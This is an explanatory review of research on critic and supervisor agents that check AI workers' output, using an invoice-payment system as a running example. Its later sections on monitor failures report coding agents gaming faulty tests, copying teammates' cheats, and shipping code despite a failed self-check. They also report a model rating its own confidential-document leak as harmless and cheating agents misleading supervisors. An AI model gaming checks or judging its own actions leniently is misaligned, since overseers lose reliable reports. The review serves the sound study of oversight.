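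Qwen3.7-Max, the worker, had to translate a program from COBOL, an old business programming language, into Python. Its version gave the same results as the original for the valid and invalid transactions it tried. The critic then entered a transaction that pushed an account balance below zero. The COBOL program stored the number without a sign, but the Python version added a minus sign, which made the record one character too long. The worker reproduced the fault, corrected the number format and passed. In the run without a critic, the worker declared success after its own comparisons, but it failed.

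These critics gave the worker an input, an expected result and the actual result, so it could check whether a repair had worked. A critic for the invoice system could similarly test the matching step with a credit note larger than the invoice or a late goods receipt.

An agent can also find such errors without a separate critic. In another run of the date task, MiniMax-M2.5 found and fixed the same error itself after a completion gate falsely reported that its work had failed verification. Errors that a critic finds may also go unfixed. On a third task, the critic confirmed that a program did not clean up properly after a cancellation, but the run reached its 45-minute limit before the worker had finished fixing it.

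Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, found no benefit from a single reviewer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 77% of 105 programming problems whether it had no review, reviewed its own work or had one separate reviewer. With two independent reviewers, it solved 75%. Success rose to 87% only when a second agent challenged the reviewer's findings before the worker made changes. Qiu and Gill suggest that a lone reviewer may approve everything without checking, or raise minor points and miss the real fault. Zhang and colleagues explicitly told their critic to run the work and approve it only if a test showed that it met the requirements. That may explain much of the difference in results, though the tasks and models also differed.

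### What the critic should see

A critic needs to see the task and the result, but whether it should also see the worker's steps is less clear. Zhang and colleagues gave some critics only the task and the worker's changes, and gave others the full trajectory as well. They also varied the critics' instructions. A *task-first* critic derived its checks from the task's requirements, while a *claim-guided* critic also looked for assumptions and claims in the worker's material and tried to disprove them.

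| Critic's instructions and material | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claim-guided, changes only | +5.9 | +5.1 |
| Task-first, changes only | +6.9 | +6.6 |
| Claim-guided, full trajectory | +8.4 | +6.1 |
| Task-first, full trajectory | +9.5 | +3.9 |

Giving the critic the full trajectory helped on Terminal-Bench and had mixed effects on SWE-bench Verified. On VisualBench, critics that saw only the changes did better. Including the trajectory also made the critic 29% to 43% more expensive on the coding benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving the critic just the task and the changes by default, which is reasonable given the cost and the inconsistent benefit.

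The worker's explanation can also mislead a critic. *LOCI* (Bousselham, Caron and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about detailed images. One agent cuts out the parts of the image that seem relevant, and a critic decides whether they are enough to answer the question. On 191 questions, the system scored 89.2% without the critic and 92.7% with a critic that saw only the cut-out images. When the critic also read the first agent's reasoning, the score fell to 87.2%, lower than with no critic. Over several rounds, wrong explanations led the critic to accept the wrong parts of the image.

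*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) studied coding agents that cheated by satisfying the automatic tests without solving the problem. Self-review reduced the cheating, but most of the agents still cheated sometimes. Separate verifiers blocked most of the cheats, but most verifiers accepted more cheats when they also saw that the code had passed the tests.

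A critic checking an invoice could receive the original file, the order, the goods receipt and the draft payment, and look up the current payment policy itself. It would not need the worker's explanation of why these match. The worker's tool calls are more useful, because they can reveal a payment submitted twice. A harness could give the critic those calls without the worker's reasoning, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this combination.

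### Does a critic only add computing?

Some of a critic's benefit might come from the extra computing it uses rather than from its being separate. The costs that Zhang and colleagues measured on Terminal-Bench count against this explanation. Gates that rejected the work added 60% to 76% to the cost and gained 2.1 to 6.0 points, while reviews added 13% to 25% and gained at least 5.9 points. After a rejection, workers typically took another 12 to 19 steps and nearly always changed files, so they did much more work without matching the critic's results.

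On SWE-bench Verified, extra self-checking with the best rejecting gate raised accuracy by 6.2 points, almost as much as the 6.6 points from the best review. But the gate brought the total cost to about one and a half times the baseline, while review added almost nothing.

Prices offer rough evidence that the critic did not help mainly by being a stronger model. The critic, Qwen3.7-Plus, costs less than a quarter as much per output token as the two larger Qwen models it reviewed, yet both gained from review on average. DeepSeek V4-Flash was the only worker clearly cheaper than the critic, so it should have been among the models that gained most if the benefit came mainly from a stronger model's help. Averaged over the four review designs, it gained the least on both benchmarks.

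The comparison does not isolate the effect of using a separate critic, though. The critic was always a different model from the worker. It also had much longer instructions, which told it to list every requirement and test each one, while the completion gates sent only short messages. Zhang and colleagues did not test a worker with the critic's instructions, or a critic that ran on the same model as the worker.

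Bousselham and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of a separate critic, because both of their agents run on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The pair scored 92.7%, compared with 85.9% for a single agent that followed the same steps with the same tools and slightly more tokens. The main difference was that the single agent could see its own reasoning when it checked the evidence. Making ten attempts and choosing the best scored 89.0% and used almost ten times as many tokens as the pair. The pair's lead over that method is only about seven questions, and the task is visual, so the result may not carry over to coding or invoices.

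Adding agents does not always work better than a simpler method that uses the same amount of computing. Huang and colleagues compared agents that debated their answers with a majority vote among independent answers. When each method used nine responses, debate scored 83.0% on school mathematics and the majority vote scored 88.2%.

### More rounds or more critics

A company that can afford more review can have the critic look again after each repair, or have several critics examine the same version. Zhang and colleagues call the first *depth* and the second *width*, and tested both on Terminal-Bench with claim-guided critics that saw only the changes.

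| Review | Success | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| One critic, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| One critic, up to two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 |
| One critic, up to four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |
| Two critics, one round | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| Four critics, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 |

Most of the benefit of repeated rounds came from the second round. Four critics in a single round did almost as well as four rounds and cost 19% less. The critics themselves cost about $0.14 per attempt in both cases, but with four critics the worker received all the findings together and made one set of repairs. The disadvantage is that nobody checked those repairs. The effect of a second round also varied between models. It raised Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code from 60.7% to 58.3%. For an invoice, a second check seems worthwhile if a repair changed the amount or the account number,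 because a mistake in either could send money to the wrong place.

Extra critics add less when they make the same mistakes. If each of n critics catches a share d of errors independently, together they catch:

1 − (1 − d)^n

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reused the 150 planted errors to test pairs of reviews. One review by the model that had produced the work found about 27% of the errors, so two independent reviews should find about 47%. Two reviews by that model found 42.7%, which suggests that they tended to miss the same errors. One review by that model and one by a different model together found 56.7%. This was significantly more than two reviews by the original model found, but not significantly more than two by GPT-5.4, the strongest of the other models. The gain may therefore come from using a better reviewer rather than from mixing models. All four critics in Zhang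 and colleagues' widest test ran on the same model, so a mixed group might do better.

Using more critics also increases false alarms. In those experiments, an objection from any one critic sent the work back. If each critic wrongly objected to 10% of correct invoices and the critics erred independently, four critics together would send back about 34% of correct invoices. Each unnecessary return costs money and gives the worker another chance to introduce an error into a correct payment.

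## Should a critic give a score, a vote or evidence?

A critic should give evidence when a test can settle the question, because evidence shows what is wrong and lets someone else repeat the check. A score takes less work and helps choose among several attempts at the same task. A vote among critics makes most sense for questions of judgment, which no test can settle. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), one model chose the best of five attempts at each of 89 command-line tasks. It earned credit on 80 tasks when it gathered evidence and on 74 when it scored transcripts. However, the paper's way of counting ties may explain some of the difference, and gathering evidence took far longer.

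### Scores built from probabilities

The simplest scoring critic reads a transcript and writes a number, for example from 1 to 5. The model assigns a probability to every number on the scale, but the critic reports only the likeliest one. Suppose it puts 60% on a score of 5 and 40% on a score of 4 for one attempt, and 90% and 10% for another. Both attempts receive a 5, so they tie. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, use the average instead:

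score = Σ g × P(g), summed over every number g on the scale

The two attempts now score 4.6 and 4.9, and the second one wins.

The method also uses a 20-point scale, repeats the evaluation and asks three narrower questions: whether the work meets the task's requirements, whether the output has the expected form, and whether the logs are free of errors. The test used pairs of runs from Terminal-Bench, one successful and one failed, and measured how often the successful run scored higher. Accuracy rose from 74.7% with one evaluation to 77.5% with 16. Combining the three questions gave 78.3%, compared with at most 76.4% for any one of them. Repeating an evaluation averages out random variation but cannot remove a bias that affects every repetition.

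An ordinary judge tied on 26.7% of the pairs and the new method on none, but ties are a useful sign of doubt. In one example, two agents had rewritten a slow database query, and only one had compared its results with those of the original. Over 100 evaluations, the ordinary judge ranked the correct version higher 12 times, tied 88 times and never ranked the wrong one higher. The averaged 20-point score was higher for the correct version 77 times and for the wrong one 23 times. The score is therefore better for picking a winner, since breaking the judge's ties at random would give about 56 correct choices. But the ordinary judge is better for approving a payment, because a tie can go to a person, while a wrong preference looks the same as a correct one.

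To choose among several attempts, the method rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and turns the difference between two of them into a preference:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B))

It then picks the attempt with the highest average preference. This raised success from 83.1% to 86.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where a perfect choice would have reached 92.1%, and from 76.1% to 78.2% on SWE-bench Verified, where a perfect choice would have reached 84.4%. The method therefore achieved about 38% of the possible gain on Terminal-Bench and 25% on SWE-bench.

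Sun and colleagues later ran this method on 180 attempts and found that 139 of the scores fell between 0.45 and 0.55. On 14 of the 36 tasks, the best attempt led the second by less than 0.02. They consider this a weakness because tiny differences decide the ranking. The formula probably causes part of the bunching, because it gives even a perfect attempt a preference of only 0.73 over a worthless one, and a lead of four points on the 20-point scale gives about 0.55. Scores that are close together can still rank the attempts correctly.

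More seriously, the invoice system usually has only one draft payment to judge, so a ranking is of little use. Finance staff cannot tell from a score of 0.52 what is wrong with the draft or whether it is good enough to pay. The scoring critic also reads only the transcript, so it cannot detect a mismatch with the bank's ledger.

### A committee that votes

*An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes Paimon, a system in which a supervisor agent assigns parts of a simulation to workers that each operate one scientific program. A critic committee reviews a worker's script before the job uses expensive computing time, or the results before the worker finishes.

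The committee has two critics, which read the worker's record independently and each choose one of four labels. A voting rule with a threshold of 0.5 turns their answers into a verdict of pass, revise or fail. If exactly half the votes meets the threshold, one critic can decide the verdict alone; otherwise, both must agree.

A "revise" verdict sends the worker specific feedback, within a budget of two turns. If the subtask fails, the system clears the worker's memory and, by default, retries once. After a second failure, the supervisor receives a summary of the critics' last feedback and decides what to do.

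Adding the committee raised the share of correct scripts from 72% to 95% on a task about thermal conductivity, and from 19% to 34% on a harder one about depositing copper. It also reduced what Park and colleagues call *silent errors*, where a run finishes normally but gives a plausible, wrong result. Among runs that reached the last stage of a longer workflow, the share that gave a wrong answer within a factor of two of the correct one fell from 17.8% to 7.5%. Four of the 30 complete runs with the committee still delivered a silent error to the user.

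These tests compare the committee with no critic, so they do not show how much voting improves on a single critic. In the script tests, the critics also ran on GPT-5 and the worker on the smaller GPT-5-mini, which may explain part of the gain. The thermal conductivity task suggests that the critics' findings mattered at least as much as their votes. The worker often left out an option the calculation needs. The critic compared the script with the software's manual and named the missing option, and the worker added it.

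A designer also has to choose how many votes are enough. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) tested committees that accepted a database query only if every member judged it correct. They established the right verdicts for 492 queries by running them on ten databases, then tested every possible committee drawn from six models. Small committees of strong models accepted fewer wrong queries while still accepting many good ones, but the results depended heavily on which models were members.

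To see why they preferred unanimity to a majority, suppose the critics err independently, and each accepts 20% of bad work and rejects 5% of sound work.

| Rule | Bad work accepted | Sound work rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One critic | 20% | 5% |
| Majority of three | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| All three must accept | 0.8% | 14.3% |

A majority vote improves both figures, but it still accepts 13 times as much bad work as a unanimous vote does. For payments, requiring unanimity is probably worth the extra rejections, because a person can review them. However, critics that tend to miss the same errors can still unanimously accept bad work.

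### How Agent-as-a-Verifier gathers evidence

The critic that Sun and colleagues built produces a *certificate*, which lists what it checked, what it found and how to repeat the checks. Six model roles do the work in separate sessions. An ordinary program controls them and computes the verdict, so no model can award a pass. The process has five steps:

1. An extractor lists the worker's claims before any check runs, so the results cannot influence which claims it lists. The program adds an entry for each recorded tool call.
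2. A compiler writes the conditions that the finished work must meet. For this it sees only the task and basic information about the starting state, and nothing the worker wrote or produced. A worker therefore cannot replace the real goal with an easier one, such as passing the supplied tests.
3. A critic attacks the conditions. It tries to describe a case where every condition holds but the work is wrong, or where the work is right but a condition fails. The compiler then repairs the conditions. If an objection survives the last round, the claim stays unverified.
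4. For each condition, one role proposes a check, another runs it, and a third reviews whether the check was suitable and the result is sound.
5. The program combines the results under a fixed rule.

Each condition is either required or recommended, and it specifies what kind of evidence can settle it. The worker's recorded tool calls are enough for some conditions, while others need evidence from the delivered state, such as the file or database itself. A check can show that a condition holds or refute it. It can also be *unavailable*, when the environment does not allow it, or *failed*, when the check or its review did not finish. Evidence is either conclusive or limited, and limited evidence can support a condition but never refute it.

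Suppose a worker has drafted an $8,400 payment and reports that the invoice matches the order. The compiler writes four required conditions: the amount is the authorised one, the account is the supplier's, the goods received cover the bill, and the ledger shows no earlier payment for the same invoice. The company would have to include its current payment policy in the task, because the compiler has almost nothing else to work from. The rule then gives these verdicts:

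| What the checks find | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Live records conclusively confirm all four conditions | Verified |
| All four hold, but the evidence for the account is limited: earlier payments to it went through without complaint | Supported |
| Three hold, and the critic has no access to the goods-receipt system | Partial |
| The ledger search times out, or the only evidence for the amount is the worker's own log | Unverified |
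| The ledger shows that the company has already paid the invoice | Refuted |

One conclusive refutation of a required condition makes the verdict "refuted", regardless of the results of the other checks. Breaking a recommendation, such as the one to quote the invoice number in the payment, only lowers an otherwise perfect result to "partial". The verdict does not depend on the worker's reasoning, so a correct draft can pass even if the worker explained it badly.

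An "unverified" verdict means the critic has abstained. The harness can send a refuted draft back to the worker with the evidence, but an unverified one needs another check or a person. Under Sun and colleagues' rule as written, a draft gets "partial" even if every required check was unavailable, so a company that paid on a "partial" verdict could pay without any evidence.

### What the lead of six tasks means

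The test used five recorded attempts at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. All five attempts had passed on 50 tasks and all five had failed on three, so the choice between attempts mattered on only the other 36.

| Critic | All 89 tasks | The 36 tasks where selection matters |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from transcripts (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 74 | 24 |
| Scores from token probabilities (DeepSeek V4-Flash, earlier result) | about 78 | about 28 |
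| Evidence (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 80 | 30 |
| Perfect choice | 86 | 36 |

The evidence critic earned credit on a task if a passing attempt ranked first or tied for first. This is generous when attempts tie, because a critic that gave all five attempts the same verdict would earn credit on all 36 tasks. In practice someone has to pick one attempt, so a fairer count would give half a point when a passing and a failing attempt tie for first. If 12 of the 30 credited tasks were such ties, the evidence critic's lead would disappear.

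Sun and colleagues do not state how they counted ties for the scoring critic, or how many ties there were. Applying the same rule to both critics would still favour the evidence critic, because its five-verdict scale produces more ties than averaged scores do. The paper also describes the tie-breaker once as the number of broken recommendations and once as the share of conditions verified. The second would leave fewer ties.

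The scoring critic was also at a disadvantage because GPT-5.6 Luna does not provide token probabilities. The critic had to write out its scores instead, which lost the averaging that is central to the method. With DeepSeek V4-Flash, which does provide them, the method solved about 78 tasks, only two fewer than the evidence critic. That comparison involves different models, so it does not show which method is better.

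The experiment also does not isolate the effect of the verdict's form, because the evidence critic could inspect the finished files and run programs, while the scoring critic only read transcripts. The results support giving a critic access to the finished work and time to test it, but they are weaker evidence on whether it should then report a score or a certificate.

### Mistakes, cost and a flawed grader

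The evidence critic missed six of the 36 tasks, in three ways. On two, it verified a failing attempt by comparing it with something the worker had produced. On another two, it rejected the only passing attempt because it read a requirement too literally. On the last two, the decisive checks could not run, in one case because they needed an image model that the test environment could not support.

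The first of these mistakes would be dangerous for payments. If a worker has just replaced a supplier's account number with a fraudster's, a check that compares the draft payment with the stored number will pass. The critic should compare the draft with the number that was on record before the task began, and confirm any change through another source.

A stronger model avoids some of these errors. Sun and colleagues took several tasks on which they knew GPT-5.6 Luna had made mistakes and reran them with GPT-5.6 Terra. In one task, a worker had ranked documents wrongly, and Luna verified the answer by comparing it with the worker's own ranking. Terra reported only that the file matched the record, and returned "partial". But both models accepted a repaired database after checking it against the worker's own repair, and they rejected a correct video program because it imported one module that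 the task had not listed.

Checking an attempt took tens of minutes, while producing it took about three minutes and cost $0.02. The scoring critic needed about five comparisons per task, at a few seconds each. An invoice system could avoid much of the slow checking because most invoices must meet the same conditions. The company could write the checks once as ordinary database queries and use models only for unusual cases.

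Sun and colleagues also attached the critic to an agent so that the agent received counterexamples while it worked. The agent then solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks instead of 63, and 45 of 50 tasks that involve finding security flaws instead of 37. But it ran about ten times as long, and the agent without the critic was not given comparable extra time, so some of the gain may come from the extra work.

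In one case the critic found an error that the benchmark's grader had missed. The task was to write fast code to find a matrix's dominant eigenvalue and its eigenvector. One worker added a shortcut for 2×2 matrices. After trying 4,083 inputs, the critic found a matrix, with entries ranging from about 0.5 to 5 × 10²³, for which rounding made the shortcut return a wrong answer. The standard routine handled the same matrix correctly. The grader had given the code full marks because its correctness tests used only one random matrix of each size and its speed test discarded the answers.

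Sun and colleagues call this *reward hacking*, satisfying a grader without doing what the task requires. It may instead have been an ordinary rounding bug, since the shortcut is valid in exact arithmetic, but the worker's own late stress test had reported a failure of this kind and the worker delivered the code anyway. Either way, the case slightly weakens the main comparison, because the counts of 80 and 74 rely on the same grader, which gives a critic no credit for rejecting work that it wrongly passes. Other Terminal-Bench tasks have also needed repairs, and version 4.0 corrected the instructions, environments or graders of 19 tasks and removed others that had become too easy.

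### What a program can check

An executable check needs a definite condition and access to the records needed to tell whether it is met. Much of the invoice work meets both requirements, though every step except payment itself requires some judgment.

| Step | What a program can check | What remains a matter of judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the invoice | The lines add up to the total | Whether odd text in the file is an attempt to instruct the agent |
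| 2. Match it to an order | Prices, quantities and review flags agree | Whether the supplier's reason for a price rise is acceptable |
| 3. Change bank details | The new number matches the request | Whether the request is genuine |
| 4. Draft the payment | The amount is authorised and no other draft exists | Whether to pay part of a disputed bill |
| 5. Execute the payment | An approval exists and the ledger shows one payment | Little, if the earlier steps are sound |
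| 6. Email the supplier | The address, amount and payment status match the records | Whether the wording is misleading or reveals something confidential |

When no program can test a claim, a document can sometimes provide evidence. In *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026), models answered questions that require linking facts from several passages. The model stated one fact at a time, and a separately trained verifier checked whether the passages supported it. If they did not, the verifier explained the problem and the model revised that step before continuing. Accuracy was on average 8.8 percentage points higher than with the strongest baseline. Having the models check their own steps lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 75.2%. The test left out questions whose answers the passages did not fully support, so the gains may be smaller with ordinary documents.

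A verifier of this kind could confirm that a supplier's email announces a 4% price rise from March, but not that the supplier's costs rose or that the company should accept the increase. A committee of critics could vote on whether the supplier's explanation is plausible, and a split vote would be a good reason to ask a person.

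## How do supervisors and critics fail?

Supervisors and critics often fail without visible signs. A critic that has stopped working can look like a strict one, several critics can miss the same error, and work that a critic has rejected can still influence other agents. Experiments have produced all three failures, and researchers have tested only some of the remedies they propose.

### A panel that could almost never approve

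*VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes a system of the same name that worked on an open problem in coding theory. Two people exchange bits while an adversary erases some of them, and the problem is to find the largest share of erasures that still lets a message get through. Mathematicians can build codes that tolerate 3/5 and have proved that none tolerates 2/3, but they do not know the exact limit. The system wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, which no proof-checking program could read, so it relied on language models to check them.

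A coordinator first decided whether an attempt claimed to be a complete proof. If it did, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed it as critics. The system accepted a proof only if all three approved, so a single mistaken approval could not decide the result. If a critic returned an error or an unreadable answer, the harness recorded a rejection, which stopped unchecked proofs from getting through.

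Technical failures involving one critic blocked most of the proofs that reached Xu and colleagues' three-critic panel. The researchers ran the system three times, each time with a different model writing the proofs. The runs took 187 hours and cost $5,694 in total. The system made 37 attempts, and 12 of them reached the critics. For ten of those 12, Claude, one of the critics, returned no usable verdict. Eight times the harness could not parse its answer, and twice the connection to the model returned an error. The harness recorded each failure as a rejection, which made acceptance impossible whatever the other two critics decided. The runs finished normally, and although the stored reasons mentioned the failures, the verdicts were the same as for real rejections. Xu and colleagues suspect a fault in how the harness read Claude's answers, but they have not confirmed it.

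A safeguard meant to stop agents from creating sub-agents beyond level 5 also failed silently. It held when GPT-5.4 wrote the proofs, but the Claude run reached level 8 and the Gemini run reached level 108.

In the invoice system, the same two rules would block every payment if one critic lost its connection to the purchasing database. Finance staff would see a long list of rejected drafts and might spend days looking for faults in the invoices.

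### Three approvals that no expert has judged

In three of the 12 cases, Gemini approved an attempt that GPT-5.4 rejected. All three attempts claimed that the limit is exactly 2/3, and Gemini described one argument as "mathematically rigorous, complete". A system with Gemini as its only critic would have announced a solution three times. Xu and colleagues conclude that using different models as critics prevented this.

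The evidence for that conclusion is weak. No expert has judged the three proofs, so the experiment shows that the models disagreed but not which one was right. The researchers also did not run the same critic twice, so a second review by Gemini might have blocked the approvals too. Claude gave a usable verdict in only two of the 12 cases, so GPT-5.4 was the only critic that objected in at least one of the three disputes. Because ten of the 12 attempts came from the run in which Gemini wrote the proofs, at least one of Gemini's approvals was of its own model's work. Twelve cases on one problem are too few to estimate how often any of this would happen elsewhere.

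### Objections that became lemmas

The system also kept a library of lemmas, small results that later attempts can build on. An extractor collected them from proof attempts and the critics' reviews, keeping only those stated and proved in the text. Of the 93 lemmas it added, 24 came from reviews of attempts that the panel had rejected.

In one review, a critic pointed out that a proof's own equation gave p = 4/9, not 5/8. The library stored this as a standalone result, with no indication to later agents that it corrected a failed argument. The library also stored a trivial lemma: if p lies between 3/5 and 4/5, then p is greater than 3/5.

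Of the 1,469 answers that the library gave agents, 174 cited at least one lemma from a review. Nearly all of those answers went to the GPT-5.4 run, which never sent a proof to the critics but shared its library with the other runs. It is unknown whether the lemmas did any harm, because Xu and colleagues did not compare runs with and without them. The other 69 lemmas also came from unverified attempts. The researchers call all 24 lemmas from reviews the product of refutations, which is slightly overstated because three of the reviews approved the attempt.

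The extractor was much stricter with proofs. The library contained eight attempts from a trial in which the researchers had told the prover to invent an argument and claim success. The extractor took an average of 0.25 lemmas from each of these, compared with 3.82 from each genuine attempt. The designers had planned for bad proofs but had not considered that a critic's sentence might be true only in context. For example, a critic checking invoices might write that a bill "would match if 400 units had arrived". If the agents' shared memory keeps only "400 units arrived", a worker agent could later pay for goods the company never received.

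### The arithmetic of unanimity

Suppose that each critic approves sound work with probability a and bad work with probability b. If n critics make their errors independently and all of them must approve, then:

P(sound work passes) = aⁿ

P(bad work passes) = bⁿ

With b at 20%, as in the earlier comparison of voting rules, and a at 90%, the results are:

| Number of critics | Sound work that passes | Bad work that passes |
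|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% |
| 3 | 73% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 59% | 0.03% |

In an example with 1,000 draft payments, 50 of them wrong, a single critic lets ten wrong payments through and stops 135 drafts, 95 of them sound. If three critics must all approve each draft, they let through fewer than one wrong payment on average, but they stop about 307 drafts, about 257 of them sound.

Technical failures make the false alarms worse. If one of the three critics returns no verdict in 10 of 12 cases, as Claude did, and the harness counts each failure as a rejection, the share of sound work that passes falls from 73% to 12%.

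The figure of 0.8% depends entirely on independence. Suppose that each critic still approves 20% of bad work, but that half of those approvals come from a blind spot that all three share. One bad item in ten then fools every critic. On the other nine, each critic errs independently 11.1% of the time, which keeps its overall rate at 20%. The share of bad work that passes is now:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³ ≈ 10.1%

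This is nearly 13 times as much as under independence, and extra critics with the same blind spot can never bring it below 10%.

### How alike critics' mistakes are

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent models' errors really are. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, with 1,000 pairs of sentences in the main test. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, a panel of k judges is worth roughly this many independent votes:

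effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02% of the pairs they agreed on unanimously.

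Some of those 29 may be defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagree. But ambiguity does not explain the whole result, since the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. On a different task, where the judges chose the better of two responses, it was worth 1.99. None of the judges ran tests or looked up records, so the mistakes of critics that gather their own evidence may overlap less.

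Choosing models from different developers helped very little. Models from the same family made only slightly more correlated errors than models from different families, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers. Giving better judges more weight and refining the vote in other ways closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve. On two further sets of sentence problems, the best single model beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points.

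Very large panels have the same problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, applied a similar measure to 32 models and again found about two effective votes. They also tested small panels made up of the five or seven most accurate models. When they replaced one or two models whose errors duplicated those of the others with individually less accurate models that made different mistakes, the panels' accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points.

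Correlation may also increase as models improve. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far two models agree beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The correction matters because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. Observed agreement also accounts for the probability each model gives to every answer, so two models count as more alike when they choose the same wrong answer. Among 130 models, the more accurate made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The study used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old, so it is a reason to worry about the trend but is little evidence of how similar today's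 critics are.

### Critics that favour their own model

Models also tend to judge similar models more leniently. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers to open questions without an answer key. Each judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was clearly more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions. The study shows only a correlation, because the researchers could not make a model less similar to the judge without also changing its ability.

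The bias can be extreme when a model rates an action in the conversation where it took that action. Khullar and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own act. Ratings shifted towards leniency five to ten times as often as they shifted the other way. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports that models answering questions about medical images favoured their own answers more strongly, on average, when those answers were wrong.

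This bias does not appear in every task, however. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) offered models corrections to drafts that broke a simple rule, such as a requirement to write in capital letters. A program had confirmed that each correction worked. Models rejected 15.3% of the corrections to their own drafts, while other models rejected 20.4% of the same corrections. The difference was not significant, and with only 85 drafts the study could have missed a moderate bias. It also tested whether a model accepts a correction it is given, which is easier than finding the error.

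The obvious remedy is to have a different model do the checking. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and found that gains were largest when the checker came from a different model family and smallest when a model checked itself. They measured the gain as the share of accepted answers that were correct minus the share of all answers that were correct. If a model is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers that pass the check are right, the gain is 15 points. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

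Part of this difference may have other causes. A strong model that checks other families is often checking weaker models, which leave more room for improvement. Some recent models also check their work while they answer, as Qwen3 did in 96% of its outputs, so a second check has less to find. The result is still compatible with Kohli's. A critic from another family is usually better than self-checking, but its errors are far from independent of the worker's.

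### Why a rejected cheat still spread

A critic can also reach the right verdict and still fail to contain the problem. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. Vaid fixed the designs and predictions in advance.

Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that required a wrong answer. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the test and told them to stop and report any task they could not complete as specified. An automated check labelled a submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one, so it accepted code tailored to the faulty test and rejected correct programs. Agents in teams could also read a shared record of their teammates' code.

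In the first experiments, which used GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Telling agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted led 30 of 68 to cheat, even with no cheat in the record.

Vaid then showed agents the same cheat with different labels. They copied it far less often when it was marked as rejected in the record, but most still copied it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and assigned the labels. It approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 workers who then saw the cheat in the record cheated too.

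Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. The first is that agents treat an "accepted" label as permission, and they often cited it in their written reasoning. The second is that the record shows agents how to cheat, even when the cheat was rejected. Every honest program failed the faulty test, so the cheat was the only example of code that passed, and agents could run the visible tests to confirm that it worked. Cheating also rose from 0% to 14% when agents saw honest teammates fail, even when the record contained no cheat.

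These results may not apply to every model or workplace. About 80% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied one kind of cheat in 52% to 85% of its submissions, while GPT-5.5 almost never did. A company therefore cannot assume that one developer's models are immune.

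The same study found that cheating agents can mislead an honest supervisor. When supervisors could see which agents' work had passed the tests, several gave more work to a cheating agent than to an honest version of the same model. When a supervisor combined solutions from four agents, the final version sometimes contained cheats if no honest solution had passed, but almost never if one had. Judging agents only on results that a separate verifier has confirmed might prevent this, but the study did not test whether it changes how supervisors assign work.

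An invoice system could develop a similar habit. Suppose a bug makes the matching program reject correct invoices in a foreign currency, and one worker gets a payment through by adding a false "adjustment" line. If a critic rejects the draft but leaves it in the shared log, other workers can still learn the trick from it. The tests, the log and the critic's instructions also need protection, because an agent must not be able to change what checks it.

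### Which remedies researchers have tested

Most of the tests below come from a single study, so they show that a remedy can work but not how well it would work elsewhere.

| Failure | Proposed remedy | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| The harness counts a critic's error as a rejection | Record an abstention and alert staff at once | No |
| The library stores an objection as an established result | Leave reviews out, or label each lemma with its source and the verdict | No |
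| Critics miss the same errors | Use models from different families | Yes, with little benefit |
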